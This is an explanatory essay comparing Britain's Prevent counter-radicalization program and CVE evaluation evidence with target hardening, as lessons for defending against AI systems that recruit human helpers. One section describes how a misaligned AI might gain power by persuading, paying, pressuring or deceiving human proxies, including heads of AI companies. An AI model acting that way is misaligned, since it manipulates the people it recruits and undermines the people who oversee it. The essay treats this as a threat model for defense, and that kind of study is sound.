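# What counter-radicalization and target hardening teach about defending against AI systems that recruit people

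## What are the two kinds of defense, and why compare them?

Governments defend against terrorism in two broad ways. They try to keep people out of violent movements by influencing what they believe and want, with school lessons, mentors and help for members who want to leave. They also limit what people are able to do by guarding the places and materials that an attack requires, with airport checkpoints and controls on the chemicals used in homemade bombs.

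The same choice comes up with AI. An AI system with a harmful goal might need people to carry out parts of it, and it could get them by persuading, befriending, paying, threatening or deceiving them. Defenders can make people harder to recruit or make recruits less useful. Almost anyone would do some of both, so the question is how much of each. Counter-terrorism may offer guidance, since Britain has run both kinds of defense side by side for more than twenty years. Programs that work on people have a weak evaluation record, while barriers have a better one that rests on a few cases. Barriers may work better, or researchers may just find them easier to measure.

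### From contact to harm

Picture a man who will hijack an airliner if nobody stops him. Several things have to happen first, roughly in this order:

1. Contact: a recruiter gets in touch with him, say in an online chat group.
2. Trust or belief: he comes to like the recruiter, or to accept the cause, or both.
3. Willingness: he agrees to take part in an attack.
4. Access: he gets himself and a weapon through the airport and onto the plane.
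5. Act: he threatens the crew and takes control of the aircraft.

A mentor might meet this man while he is warming to the recruiter or making up his mind. He would go through a metal detector later, at the access step. The mentor has to change something about the man, while the detector only has to pick up his knife. It would pick up the same knife on a cook who had forgotten it was in his pocket, because detection doesn't depend on what the carrier intends.

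The *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes the steps for getting him to the mentor. A teacher who is worried about him checks the concern with the school's safeguarding lead and then sends a referral to the police. Specialist officers assess how susceptible he is to radicalization and what risk he poses. If they think the case belongs in the program, it goes to a panel called Channel, which the local authority chairs and which can include police, social services, teachers and health workers. The panel can offer him a mentor, theological guidance, or help with education and careers. Channel is voluntary, so he can refuse, and a parent or guardian has to consent for anyone under 18.

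For the mentor to stop the hijacking, somebody has to notice the man, the police have to judge the worry well founded, he has to agree to the meetings, and the meetings have to work. The detector depends on less, because he only has to come through that door with metal on him and a guard has to act on the alarm. But he might carry a weapon with no metal in it, or see the checkpoint and attack a railway station instead. Attacking the station would be an example of what criminologists call displacement, in which attackers shift to another target, method, place or time after defenders protect the first one.

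The five steps are a way to locate defenses, not a theory of how people become violent. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, report wide agreement among researchers that there is no uniform process or common profile. Pressures and attractions combine differently in each person, and the order of the steps can change. The Norwegian researcher Bjørgo (2015), in *Counter-terrorism as crime prevention*, describes "fellow travellers" who follow their friends into a militant group because they want to belong and pick up its ideology later, so their willingness comes before their belief. Many other people hold the belief but never act on it, which is one reason why *Transnational evaluation of the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale* rejects using sympathy for violence as an early sign that someone will get involved.

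These complications matter more for counter-radicalization than for target hardening. A mentor has to know which route a particular man has taken, because a program that argues against an ideology will do little for someone who joined for companionship. Airport screeners don't need to know this, since he has to board the plane whatever his reasons are.

### Working on people

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support or use violence for a cause. Researchers often separate it into cognitive radicalization, where someone adopts extremist beliefs, and behavioral radicalization, where someone becomes involved in violence.

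Countering violent extremism, or CVE, is the usual name for non-coercive programs that try to stop people from being drawn into violent extremism or help them to leave it. CREST's *Countering Violent Extremism*, a guide from a British security research center, contrasts CVE with arrests and other coercive measures meant to break up plots. It also notes that governments and agencies interpret the term differently and that many have no clear definition. The NSW Government's *CVE glossary*, from the Australian state of New South Wales, uses a broader definition that includes work on the social effects of violent extremism.

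CVE borrows three levels of prevention from public health. Primary prevention works with whole populations. For example, the hijacker's school could have taught every pupil how extremist recruiters operate, years before anyone had reason to worry about him. Secondary prevention works with people thought to be at risk, as the mentor does. Tertiary prevention works with people already involved, often after a conviction. If the man went to prison for plotting the hijacking, a counselor who saw him there would be doing tertiary work. In practice, a single program can work at more than one level, and Lewis and colleagues describe some that take both people at risk and convicted offenders.

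Experts also disagree about what these programs should try to achieve. Disengagement means giving up violent activity, and deradicalization means giving up the beliefs behind it. A hijacker who wants no further part in hijacking but still thinks the cause is just has disengaged without deradicalizing. That may be enough to keep passengers safe, but someone who keeps the beliefs may be easier to recruit again. According to Lewis and colleagues, states first concentrated on disengagement, through arrest or incentives, and later became more interested in changing beliefs.

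### Working on targets and means

Target hardening means making a target or a means of attack physically harder to reach or use. Specialists often use the term more narrowly. *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps*, a manual for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, uses it for physical barriers such as steering locks, anti-robbery screens and bullet-resistant shields for taxi drivers. The manual lists airport screening under controlling access to facilities and safer handguns under controlling tools and weapons, but advises readers not to worry about which measure goes where, since the categories overlap. The broad sense, which covers all three categories, is the useful one for a comparison with CVE.

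Target hardening is based on situational crime prevention, which tries to change the situations in which crimes happen rather than the causes of criminality. *Reducing the opportunities for terrorism* (2009) applies this theory to political violence. The chapter recommends protecting the most vulnerable targets, controlling the tools and weapons that terrorists use, and altering other conditions that make their work easier. It distinguishes this approach from winning "hearts and minds", and it treats terrorism as crime with a political motive. That motive hardly affects the design of the defenses. A hijacker faces the same checkpoint whether he wants a ransom, wants asylum or wants to die for a cause.

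The two approaches overlap somewhat. Bjørgo's account of situational prevention includes raising the effort and risk of a crime and reducing its benefits, but it also includes reducing provocations and removing excuses, which act on the offender's state of mind.

### Diffuse defense and point defense

Countering violent extremism (CVE) and target hardening are terms from policing and policy, and two more abstract terms fit AI better. A diffuse defense tries to make many people less likely to be recruited, without knowing who will be approached. A point defense guards a step that an attacker must get through, regardless of what the attacker or helper believes.

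School lessons about recruiters are a diffuse defense, and the metal detector is a point defense. The mentor is harder to classify, but on balance he is closer to the diffuse end. Although he works with one named person, he depends on belief and willingness, just as the lessons do. The system that finds his clients also has to cover every school and clinic, because nobody knows where the next recruit will turn up.

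A point defense can also be a procedure, rather than a machine or a wall. An airport that checks the background of everyone who applies to handle baggage has a point defense at the staff entrance. It needs one because baggage handlers are insiders, meaning people with authorized access to a protected place, system or material. If the recruiter wins over a handler who already has a pass, the access step was complete before the recruitment began, and the passenger checkpoint won't stop the handler, who uses the staff entrance.

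Diffuse defenses have a different problem because hardly anyone they reach would ever have hijacked a plane. The base rate of an outcome is how common it is in a group before anyone is tested or treated. Suppose, for illustration, that one pupil in a million would otherwise become a hijacker. If a country taught the lesson to a million children and it worked perfectly, there would be one fewer hijacking, which no one would be able to see. The mentor has a similar problem. If his client never attacks anyone, the mentoring may have worked, or the man might not have attacked anyone anyway. An evaluation has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the program, before crediting the program with anything. Checkpoints have this problem too, since most of the knives that guards find belong to people like the cook.

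### The four parts of CONTEST

Britain's counter-terrorism strategy, CONTEST, makes this distinction part of how the government is organized. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023) describes a four-part framework whose core has stayed the same since 2003. *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, lists the same four parts. Each part would deal with the hijacker differently.

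| Part | Aim | In the hijacker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism | A mentor talks with him before he commits himself |
| Pursue | Stop terrorist attacks | Detectives uncover the plot and arrest him |
| Protect | Strengthen protection against an attack | A checkpoint keeps his weapon off the plane |
| Prepare | Minimize the impact of an attack | Emergency services rescue and treat the passengers |

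Prevent is the CVE part, and its three objectives roughly match the three levels: tackling the ideological causes of terrorism, intervening early with susceptible people, and helping those already involved to disengage. Protect is the hardening part, and it covers much more than checkpoints. The Home Office includes restrictions on materials for homemade explosives, reports of suspicious purchases of precursor chemicals, border equipment that detects radioactive material, and vetting to catch insiders in the transport industry.

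The strategy groups its parts by how they affect risk. Prevent and Pursue reduce the threat, Protect reduces vulnerability, and Prepare reduces the impact. Prevent is therefore grouped with arrests and investigations, although unlike them it depends on consent. Pursue is also the part that can act against recruiters, whom a comparison of only counter-radicalization and target hardening would leave out.

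Bjørgo makes the same distinction in his academic work. Of his nine mechanisms for preventing terrorism, one is reducing recruitment and another is protecting vulnerable targets. He would probably object to asking which is better, because he thinks policies that rely on a few repressive mechanisms become heavy-handed and make the problem worse, while softer measures reduce the need for hard ones. That is a fair warning against declaring one mechanism the best, but a defender dividing a budget still needs some idea of what each one adds.

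### Why an AI system might want human helpers

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It would have practical reasons to recruit people. People can go to a building and plug something in. They have the legal standing to sign a lease or register a company. They have money, bank accounts, and credentials that get them through identity checks, and some have a pass to a laboratory or a data center. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power through "a portfolio of human proxies", backing many people and giving more support to those who make progress. It names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, since their models write code that runs almost everywhere. The post relies on the careers of dictators such as Lenin and Bonaparte, and it says an AI would probably have quicker routes to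 power anyway, so it supports the possibility without measuring how likely it is. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* similarly presents this as one of many ways a takeover might go. The Home Office notes that hostile states already use terrorist groups and criminals as proxies because it lets them deny involvement.

AI-driven recruitment means an AI system getting people to act for its ends, or for the ends of whoever directs it, through belief, attachment, pay, pressure or deception. This includes cases where the AI may be doing exactly what its user intended, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to find couriers.

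### How far the comparison might stretch

The five steps still make sense if the recruiter is a chatbot. The chatbot contacts the man, wins his trust and persuades him, and he still has to get on the plane. But this is an analogy, and it needs to be justified at each step.

Deception is the most obvious problem for the comparison. Suppose a chatbot pays a traveler to carry a knife, wrapped as a birthday present, to a stranger on the flight. The traveler doesn't know about the knife, doesn't support any cause, and hasn't agreed to do anything violent. A mentor would have no extremist belief to address, though a general lesson about carrying parcels for strangers might have helped. The security checkpoint would be as likely to find the knife as if the traveler had known about it.

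Another difference weakens the case for checkpoints. Many of the favors an AI system might ask for, such as renting a server or opening an account, don't pass through anything like an airport, so someone would have to build the checkpoint first. A chatbot can also approach thousands of people at once and lose nothing when nearly all of them refuse, so a lesson that halves the number who say yes might still leave it with more helpers than it needs. Finally, a company that runs a chatbot may be able to retrain it or switch it off, which no government could do to al-Qaeda's recruiters.

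## Do programs that try to stop radicalization work?

Several kinds of counter-radicalization program change how people answer questions about other groups and about violence. Almost no study has measured whether a program kept anyone from joining a violent group or carrying out an attack. Some programs seem to have done harm. The evidence is thinnest for individual mentoring, which is how Britain would try to reach the man in the hijacking example.

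Much of this evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study of a question and keep those that meet rules set in advance. The studies they find vary a lot in strength. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to the program or to a comparison group, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the program. A quasi-experiment also has a comparison group, but people aren't assigned to it by chance. The weakest evaluations only question participants before and after the program, without a comparison group, so they can't separate the program's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

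### Counter-narratives

Extremist recruiters often tell a story in which an enemy threatens the listener's people and only violence can stop it. A counter-narrative is a message that challenges such a story, for example by showing members of the supposed enemy behaving kindly, retelling the same events from another side, or disputing the story directly. The people who make counter-narratives hope that someone who stops believing the story will also stop seeing violence as a way to get what he wants.

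*Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) searched 2,063 records and found 19 experiments that met its criteria, 12 of them randomized. Across 11 of the randomized studies, counter-narratives reduced risk factors for radicalization, such as hostility toward another group, by 0.38 standard deviations. The average person who saw a counter-narrative scored lower on those risk factors than about 65% of the people who didn't. That effect is small, though chance alone would rarely produce it.

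The seven studies without randomization averaged a reduction of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since weak designs usually exaggerate a program's effect. The type of message may be the reason, because four of the seven relied on persuasion, for example through a video game in which players took the role of the Palestinian president. Persuasion also failed in the only randomized study that tried it.

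Most of the participants were students, and many of the experiments dealt with ordinary prejudice. In one, Israeli high school students read about Poles who had helped Jews during the Holocaust and watched a presentation by one of these helpers. Afterwards they felt about half a standard deviation more similar to Polish people. Carthy and colleagues suspect that meeting a Pole may have had more effect than reading the stories. Few of these teenagers were likely to have been at risk of joining a terrorist group.

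Only three studies tried to measure the intention to act violently, the outcome the reviewers cared about most, and none found that counter-narratives had an effect on it. But their measures were loose. One study asked Americans whether they would support using the US military to reduce the influence of Islam in other countries. The other two asked people in Germany whether they agreed with extremist statements. Someone could agree with any of this without ever thinking of hurting anyone themselves, so these results are weak evidence against counter-narratives.

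Evidence from real campaigns is scarcer still. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs*, found three evaluations good enough to include and called the results encouraging. One covered American-sponsored programs in Mali that included radio broadcasts. The other two covered online campaigns, where researchers measured audiences by counting clicks, likes and comments. People can click on a message without changing their minds, which is why Carthy and colleagues left out studies that had only counted likes and shares.

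### Inoculation

A counter-narrative usually answers a story that people already believe, while inoculation comes earlier. The teacher or researcher warns people that someone is going to try to persuade them, then gives them arguments against what they are about to hear. The method is named after vaccination because a small early exposure is supposed to build resistance to later persuasion.

The counter-narrative review includes one inoculation experiment. Before showing participants conspiratorial propaganda against the government, Banas and Richards warned one group about it and gave them counterarguments, while a control group watched a video about sushi. The warned group scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on conspiratorial and anti-government attitudes. That was the largest average effect of the four techniques in the review, but the differences between techniques were not statistically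 significant, and one experiment can't establish that inoculation works better than the others.

Inoculation is an almost purely diffuse defense, since a school can give every pupil the same warning. But the school has to give the warning before a recruiter reaches the pupils, and it has to anticipate what he will say. Inoculation would do little for Bjørgo's "fellow travellers", who join for companionship.

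### School and community programs

Most school and community programs try to build what researchers call protective factors, rather than argue about extremism. These factors include self-esteem, critical thinking, a job, and friends from other backgrounds. The theory is that people who have them will have less use for what an extremist group offers.

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues started with 11,836 documents and found 56 evaluations of programs for whole populations or people at risk. They excluded 23 because the methods were too poor. Of the other 33, 18 reported mostly positive results, seven were mixed and eight were mostly negative. All eight negative evaluations concerned Britain's Prevent program. Only one of the 33 looked at a program aimed at the violent far right.

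The programs were fairly good at improving protective factors but less good at reducing support for violence, when this was measured. The aid organization Mercy Corps evaluated a job-training program in Afghanistan with 729 participants, using a design the reviewers describe as very robust. The training made people more employable but didn't make their attitudes less radical. A Dutch program called Diamant, which helped Muslim teenagers with their sense of identity and with finding work, has two published evaluations, each covering 46 participants. The reviewers cite one as evidence that the program lowered violent radical attitudes and the other as evidence that it didn't.

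An evaluation in Montgomery County, Maryland, is among the more careful because it had a comparison group. WORDE, a Muslim-led organization, ran the program, which brought together people of different backgrounds for multicultural events and volunteer work such as preparing food for homeless people. Williams, Horgan and Evans (2016), in *Evaluation of a Multi-Faceted, U.S. Community-Based, Muslim-Led CVE Program*, first asked participants what they got out of it. Their answers included feeling less lonely and having a sense of purpose. From these benefits, the evaluators chose 14 that earlier research had linked to extremism or to conflict between groups, and turned them into a questionnaire.

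The evaluators then compared people who had volunteered or attended multicultural events only through WORDE with people who had done so only through other organizations. To make the groups more alike, they adjusted for nine characteristics, including religious dogmatism, political extremism and trust in the police. WORDE's participants did better on 12 of the 14 outcomes, and the evaluators saw no unintended effects. Williams and colleagues concluded that this was the first evidence-based program of its kind in the United States.

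Comparing volunteers with other volunteers was a good choice, since people who volunteer probably differ from people who don't. The questionnaire is a bigger problem, because it began as a list of things that WORDE's own participants valued about WORDE, which tilted the comparison in the organization's favor. A person can also be lonely and lack purpose without being close to violence, so even a real improvement on these outcomes might prevent very little violence.

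Evaluations of British community projects have reached conflicting conclusions. Ipsos MORI's *Building a Stronger Britain Together (BSBT) Progress Report 2019* (2019), which covers a government program that supported civil-society groups, reports positive changes in attitudes and more resilience to extremist influence. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, reportedly found that only two of 33 interventions from 2015 to 2018 were effective. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice Initiative Seeks Release of Unpublished Research on UK Government's Counter-Extremism Strategy* attributes that figure to a police trade publication. According to The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’*, the projects took place in schools, youth centers, sports clubs and English-language classes.

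Critics of counter-radicalization often quote the figure that only two of 33 projects were effective, but it comes from press accounts of a study. The Open Society Justice Initiative filed requests for the study itself in 2019, and the matter went as far as Britain's information regulator, the ICO. The press accounts don't explain how the researchers defined "effective". The other 31 projects may have failed a fair test, or they may have lacked good enough data to pass one. The second would be evidence of poor record-keeping more than of ineffective projects.

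### Mentoring and case management

Case management works with one person at a time rather than a whole classroom. Staff identify a client, assess his risks and needs, draw up a plan, carry it out, monitor his progress and close the case. Mentoring is often the main part of the plan, alongside help such as housing, job training or mental health care. Because people radicalize for different reasons, a tailored plan ought to work better than a standard course.

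Nobody has shown that these programs work. In their 2024 review of case management, Lewis and colleagues found 47 eligible studies of how such programs operate, but none with a design strong enough to measure whether they work. The operational studies also reported problems. Staff used risk assessment tools inconsistently, and it was unclear whether the assessments shaped the plans that followed. Practitioners also had no agreed way to interpret changes in a client. If the man in the hijacking example stopped talking about politics, his mentor might reasonably see that as progress or as a warning sign.

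The same reviewers looked at case management for other kinds of violence, where more research exists. An earlier review of mentoring and another of multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment that also works with a young person's family and surroundings, both reported mixed results. Research on ordinary violence prevention therefore doesn't provide firm evidence for counter-radicalization mentoring.

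*Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of programs outside the courts and prisons for at-risk or radicalized people up to the age of 19. The review searched 70 academic and other sources and included 29 studies. Only one provided evidence on whether the programs work, but it recorded whether the young people went on to join a violent extremist group, which is much closer to the outcome that matters than answers to a questionnaire are.

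That study, by Kolbe, took place in an unnamed East African city. All the at-risk young people in it attended a group program, and some also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent group were about 82% lower for those who got the home support, though the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 10% to 96%. The reviewers judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. Because everyone attended the group sessions, it also can't show whether those sessions helped. Still, it suggests that researchers can sometimes track recruitment itself, at least where it is common enough to count.

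Lewis and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence doesn't mean these programs are ineffective, or that arrest is a better option. That's correct, but it is a weak defense after two decades of spending on such programs. Evaluation is difficult, partly because refusing help to a comparison group raises ethical problems and security records are hard to get. But researchers in a related field have found ways around similar obstacles. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a map of research on police, courts and prisons, includes 68 evaluations that estimate an effect. Most are quasi-experiments, and the outcomes they measure vary widely and include what citizens think of the police.

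Mentoring also can't start unless somebody notices the client and speaks up. The Maryland evaluators asked people what they would do if a friend seemed to be considering extremist violence. Friends were probably in the best position to see early signs, but calling the police was by far the least likely response, which is a problem for programs that wait for police referrals. Fear of damaging the friendship made people less willing to step in, although those who feared this most tended to be the most willing. Williams and colleagues recommend training people to talk to their friends directly.

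### Disengagement programs

Disengagement programs are a form of tertiary prevention. Some also aim to deradicalize participants (Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues, 2025, *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*). CREST's *Deradicalisation programmes* lists the usual methods as mentoring, discussion of ideology or theology, help with jobs and education, and psychological support.

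The *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* drew on the same 11,836 records as the review of school and community programs, and found 17 studies robust enough to use. On average, programs that tried to change beliefs were harder to run and less effective than programs that helped people leave violence and rejoin society. Education, job training and social activities did better than religious instruction and online attempts to challenge ideology. A later check of studies from 2020 to 2024 found largely the same results.

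Disengagement may look better partly because it is easier to achieve. A man can leave a group just because he is tired or has a baby. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the theory behind counter-narratives, which assumes that people have to stop believing the group's story before they will give up violence. This is weak evidence at best, though, because the 17 studies have serious weaknesses.

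Sri Lanka is the largest single example. After defeating the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, in 2009, the government put former members through rehabilitation centers that offered education, job training and psychological help. The program's theory was that people had joined the Tigers to matter, and that a trade or a qualification could give them another way to do so. *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism*, a meta-analysis by Jugl, Lösel and colleagues (2021), includes two comparisons. In the first, the attitudes of 490 people who got the full program ended up 0.40 standard deviations less extreme than those of 111 people who got a minimal version. In the second, 179 people who had been through the program scored 0.64 standard deviations better than 144 members of the community.

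The former fighters may really have become more moderate than their neighbors after a year or more of classes and after seeing the harm the war had done, though that would be remarkable. But they had spent that time in centers run by the government that defeated them, and they probably knew which answers it wanted to hear. Staying out of an armed group was also easier for them than for members of a group that is still recruiting, because the Tigers had lost and there was no army left to rejoin.

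### Attitude scores and violence

Jugl and colleagues report the most favorable overall estimate. They screened about 14,000 records and found nine evaluations, from eight reports, that had usable figures. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in the desired direction, or 0.56 when they left out measures of behavior. Positive numbers in the table mean participants improved.

| Program | People studied | Comparison group | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behavior measures |
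|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on prejudice against Jews, Pakistan | 92 | Yes, randomized | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Sri Lankan rehabilitation, full or minimal | 601 | Yes | 0.40 | – |
| Sri Lankan rehabilitation, former participants or community | 323 | Yes | 0.64 | – |
| WORDE, United States | 179 | Yes | 0.32 (mixed outcomes) | – |
| Being Muslim Being British | 81 | No | 1.48 | – |
| Being Muslim Being Scottish | 21 | No | 0.51 | – |
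| Being Kenyan Being Muslim | 24 | No | 1.09 | −0.59 |
| Diamant, Netherlands | 46 | No | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| School workshops, Germany | 22 before, 30 after | No | 0.09 | – |

All four evaluations with a comparison group found positive effects, which is better than the field's reputation suggests. The average effect is close to the one found in much more extensive research on programs against ordinary youth violence. Jugl and colleagues think counter-radicalization could borrow methods from that work, such as training in self-control and problem-solving, which seems sensible if radicalization resembles other routes into violence.

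But results vary widely around the average. The German workshops, four sessions of 90 minutes for pupils of about 14, had almost no measurable effect, while some courses of similar length appear to have had enormous effects. Other reviewers, using different rules, have been less impressed. In *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs*, Charkawi, Dunn and Bliuc gathered 74 evaluations from 2001 to 2020, and evaluators judged the program a success in only 32% of them.

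The numbers in the table are hard to interpret, as its one randomized trial shows. A British-Pakistani psychologist gave Muslim students in Pakistan a 100-minute lecture and discussion meant to reduce prejudice against Jews and acceptance of violence toward them. The wider aim was to make the students less willing to join extremist organizations. The effects were very large, and random assignment makes it likely that the session caused them. But effects that large from a single session could fade quickly, or could partly reflect students repeating to a visiting lecturer what they had just heard.

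Even a sincere and lasting change in attitudes may not reduce violence. Most radicalized people never turn to violence, and *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) treats the reason for this as one of the field's central questions. Suppose 1,000 people in a town think that attacks on civilians are justified, and ten of them would carry one out. A program talks 300 people out of the belief. If those 300 are a fair cross-section, they include about three of the ten. If they are the people who held the belief least firmly, they may include none, and the town will face as many attackers as before. A survey would show the same 30% drop in support in both cases.

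The second case seems more likely for voluntary programs, since the most committed people have the least reason to attend. But people who would never attack anyone may still lend an attacker money or a spare room, so reducing sympathy could help even if the program reaches none of the ten. None of the evaluations in the table measured this effect.

Many of the "attitudes" are also not closely related to extremism. The largest figure in the table comes from a British course that measured value complexity, meaning the ability to hold competing values at once instead of letting one override the rest. Its Kenyan sister course, whose participants included members of the militant group al-Shabaab, would have looked very successful on attitudes alone, which improved by 1.09 standard deviations, but the behavior measure got worse by 0.59. The course had only 24 participants and no comparison group,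 so that could be a fluke. The behavior category is also broad, covering how people deal with conflict as well as their willingness to use violence.

Better evaluations can make programs look worse. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues point out that studies measuring only self-esteem tend to look more positive than those that also measure violence and side effects. So the count of 18 mostly positive evaluations partly reflects what the evaluators chose to measure. They also note that several of the programs that improved both protective factors and violent attitudes were among the best evaluated, which is probably their most encouraging finding.

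### When programs backfire

The clearest complaints are about programs aimed at an entire ethnic or religious group. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues distinguish these from programs for people who show some sign of risk, such as contact with a recruiter. Programs aimed at Muslims in general left people feeling stigmatized, discriminated against and afraid of being monitored. Programs built around surveillance in schools and health care had similar effects and led some people to censor themselves. Recruiters can use these grievances, because a government that treats all Muslims as suspects makes the "us versus them" story easier to believe.

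Some programs for Muslims who had shown no particular sign of risk did have mostly positive evaluations, including an Australian sports program, the Scottish course and Diamant. Several programs for people whom Islamist groups were actively trying to recruit also avoided the suspicion. The problem seems to come more from treating religion as a sign of danger than from working with Muslims.

Messages can also have unintended effects. In one American experiment from the counter-narrative review, participants watched film and television clips of Muslims helping other people. They became much more comfortable with, for example, renting a room to a Muslim, but their scores on a measure of stigma rose by 1.68 standard deviations, one of the largest effects in the review. Carthy and colleagues take this as a sign that a failed counter-narrative can make matters worse. However, the stigma questions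 included whether most people would think less of a Muslim, so the clips may have made viewers more aware of other people's prejudice without adding to their own.

Programs probably cause harm more often than published studies suggest, because many evaluators never looked for it. The Week reports that the Behavioural Insights Team found some British projects counterproductive, but doesn't give a number. The evidence of harm also has weaknesses. Many of the negative studies mixed the views of participants with those of people who had only heard about the program. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues infer the risk of harm from research that links discrimination to radicalization, not from cases in which a program drove someone to violence.

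## What has Britain's Prevent program shown?

Prevent has shown that a government can get teachers, police officers and doctors to report thousands of people they are worried about each year, and can offer some of those people a mentor. Nobody has shown that this reduces terrorism, and the government's own auditors consider that inherently difficult to prove. Two of the program's failures became national scandals, but most of its successes go unseen.

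### One case from referral to review

Suppose the man in the hijacking example is 16, the median age for a referral, and his school has just reported him to the police. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) describes what happens next. David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, wrote the review while he was the program's interim independent commissioner.

Counter-terrorism police first check the boy against their records. A case officer then makes an initial assessment, and a supervisor decides whether to gather more information or close the case. Officers should continue if they reasonably suspect a Prevent issue, "however minor", but to send him to a Channel panel they need reasonable grounds to believe he is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. In 2023-24, 87% of referrals stopped before a panel saw them. In most of those cases, the police directed the person to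 another service.

The panel meets once a month. If it adopts the boy's case, it picks an agency to ask him and his parents for consent to a support plan, which might cover school, work, housing or mental health. It can also hire a mentor, usually someone with ideological or theological expertise. Many mentors used to be police officers, social workers or teachers, and they normally hold at least four to six sessions. People in several parts of the country told Anderson that suitable mentors were hard to find.

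The panel closes the case when it thinks the risk has fallen far enough, when the boy refuses or withdraws consent, or when he becomes dangerous enough for the police to take over. If he refuses help and officers are still worried, they can manage him through a police-led partnership, but they can't make him talk to a mentor. The panel reviews his progress six and twelve months after he leaves and can take him back.

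### How many people get that far

Referrals to Prevent reached 10,293 in the year to September 2025, the highest on record and 39% more than a year earlier, according to official figures reported by Rennolds (2026) in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*. The table's Channel figures for that year come from *Prevent program referrals*, a summary by ASIS International, a security industry association. Most of the other figures come from the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). The periods covered by the last two rows overlap by six months.

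| Year ending | Referrals | Adopted by a panel | Consented to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 6,922 | – | 512 |
| March 2025 | 8,778 | 1,472 | 767 |
| September 2025 | 10,293 | 1,810 | 56% of those adopted |

Adoptions rose by about half, from 512 in 2023-24 to 767 the following year, on the fairest comparison, which counts people who agreed to support in both years. The official figure almost tripled, mostly because the Home Office changed how it counts. It used to count a case as adopted once the person consented, and it now counts the panel's decision, which comes earlier. The 767 people made up about 9% of referrals, the same as the average adoption rate for the previous nine years.

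Anderson heard that referrals surged in early 2025 after publicity about the Southport attack, and he thought the television drama *Adolescence* might have contributed. Schools and the police make most referrals. Friends and family made only 2% of them in 2023-24, and referrals from this group fell the next year while those from every type of institution rose. This fits the finding from Maryland that friends, who are probably the first to notice a change, are very reluctant to call the police.

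Of the 1,123 cases adopted in 2024-25 that had since closed, 949, or 85%, ended with no further concerns about radicalization. That share isn't a clear measure of success, because the panels judge their own cases. The 949 also include people whom a panel adopted only to find out whether they had a problem, and others who were already getting help elsewhere.

At least 93 of the 949 people who left with "no further concerns" apparently never agreed to support. The Home Office recorded 616 people as not consenting. Even if they included all 174 people who withdrew and all 349 whose cases were still open, 93 would remain. The 85% figure therefore doesn't measure how often mentoring works.

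### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office examined the program in November 2026. It found evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, and it praised how agencies work together on Channel panels. It also found that rising referrals, many of them for people without a clear ideology, were bringing more borderline cases to the panels and making inconsistent decisions more likely. The auditors said they could not reach a conventional conclusion on value for money because any effect on terrorism is hard to prove.

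The campaign group Prevent Watch published a statement the same day titled *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026). The title overstates the finding, since the auditors did see benefits to individuals. But the statement also relays the audit's findings that the Home Office had done only limited work to evaluate whether Channel's interventions are effective, had no transparent strategy for research and evaluation, and had delayed some of its own studies. It may be close to impossible to prove that a program prevents something as rare as terrorism, but a program can still follow up its clients and publish the results.

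*The response to the Independent Review of Prevent*, the Home Office's reply to William Shawcross's 2023 review, committed the government to "a full evaluation of Channel". Anderson reported in July 2025 that a major independent evaluation was under way and gave it considerable weight. The evaluation does not seem to have been published by early December 2026.

The Home Office has cut Prevent funding for the councils it considers priorities. *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils* (Merrick, 2026) reports that 45 of these councils shared £9.5 million in 2020-21, and that only 27 will share £4.4 million in 2026-27. Over those years the Home Office underspent its Prevent budget by an average of £5.6 million a year, or 17%, after inflation. The auditors saw little justification for the underspend, given that the department acknowledges how stretched local teams are.

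Ministers have only partly explained why the list of funded councils shrank. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked why the number had gone from 30 to 28. In *Counter-terrorism*, the minister's written answer, Jarvis (2025) said that the number had varied before, from 20 in 2012 to a peak of 44 in 2021, and that the legal duty applies with or without funding. Any council can also apply for project money. Total Prevent funding was projected to rise in cash terms, from £26.3 million in 2023-24 to £28.8 million in 2025-26, according to another written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-terrorism*. Anderson puts Prevent at about 3% of a counter-terrorism budget of more than £3 billion a year, well below what each of the other three parts of CONTEST receives.

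### Invisible successes

Anderson thinks the program's successes are unknowable, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it, while its failures are public. If the boy from the hijacking example loses interest in violence and becomes an electrician, nobody will hear about it, but if he hijacks a plane, newspapers will report that Prevent once handled his case. Ministers and journalists will blame the program even for attackers who were never referred to it.

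He says a proper test would raise the ethical problem of withholding help from a comparison group. It would also take a long time, because two or three years is too short to tell whether someone has really changed.

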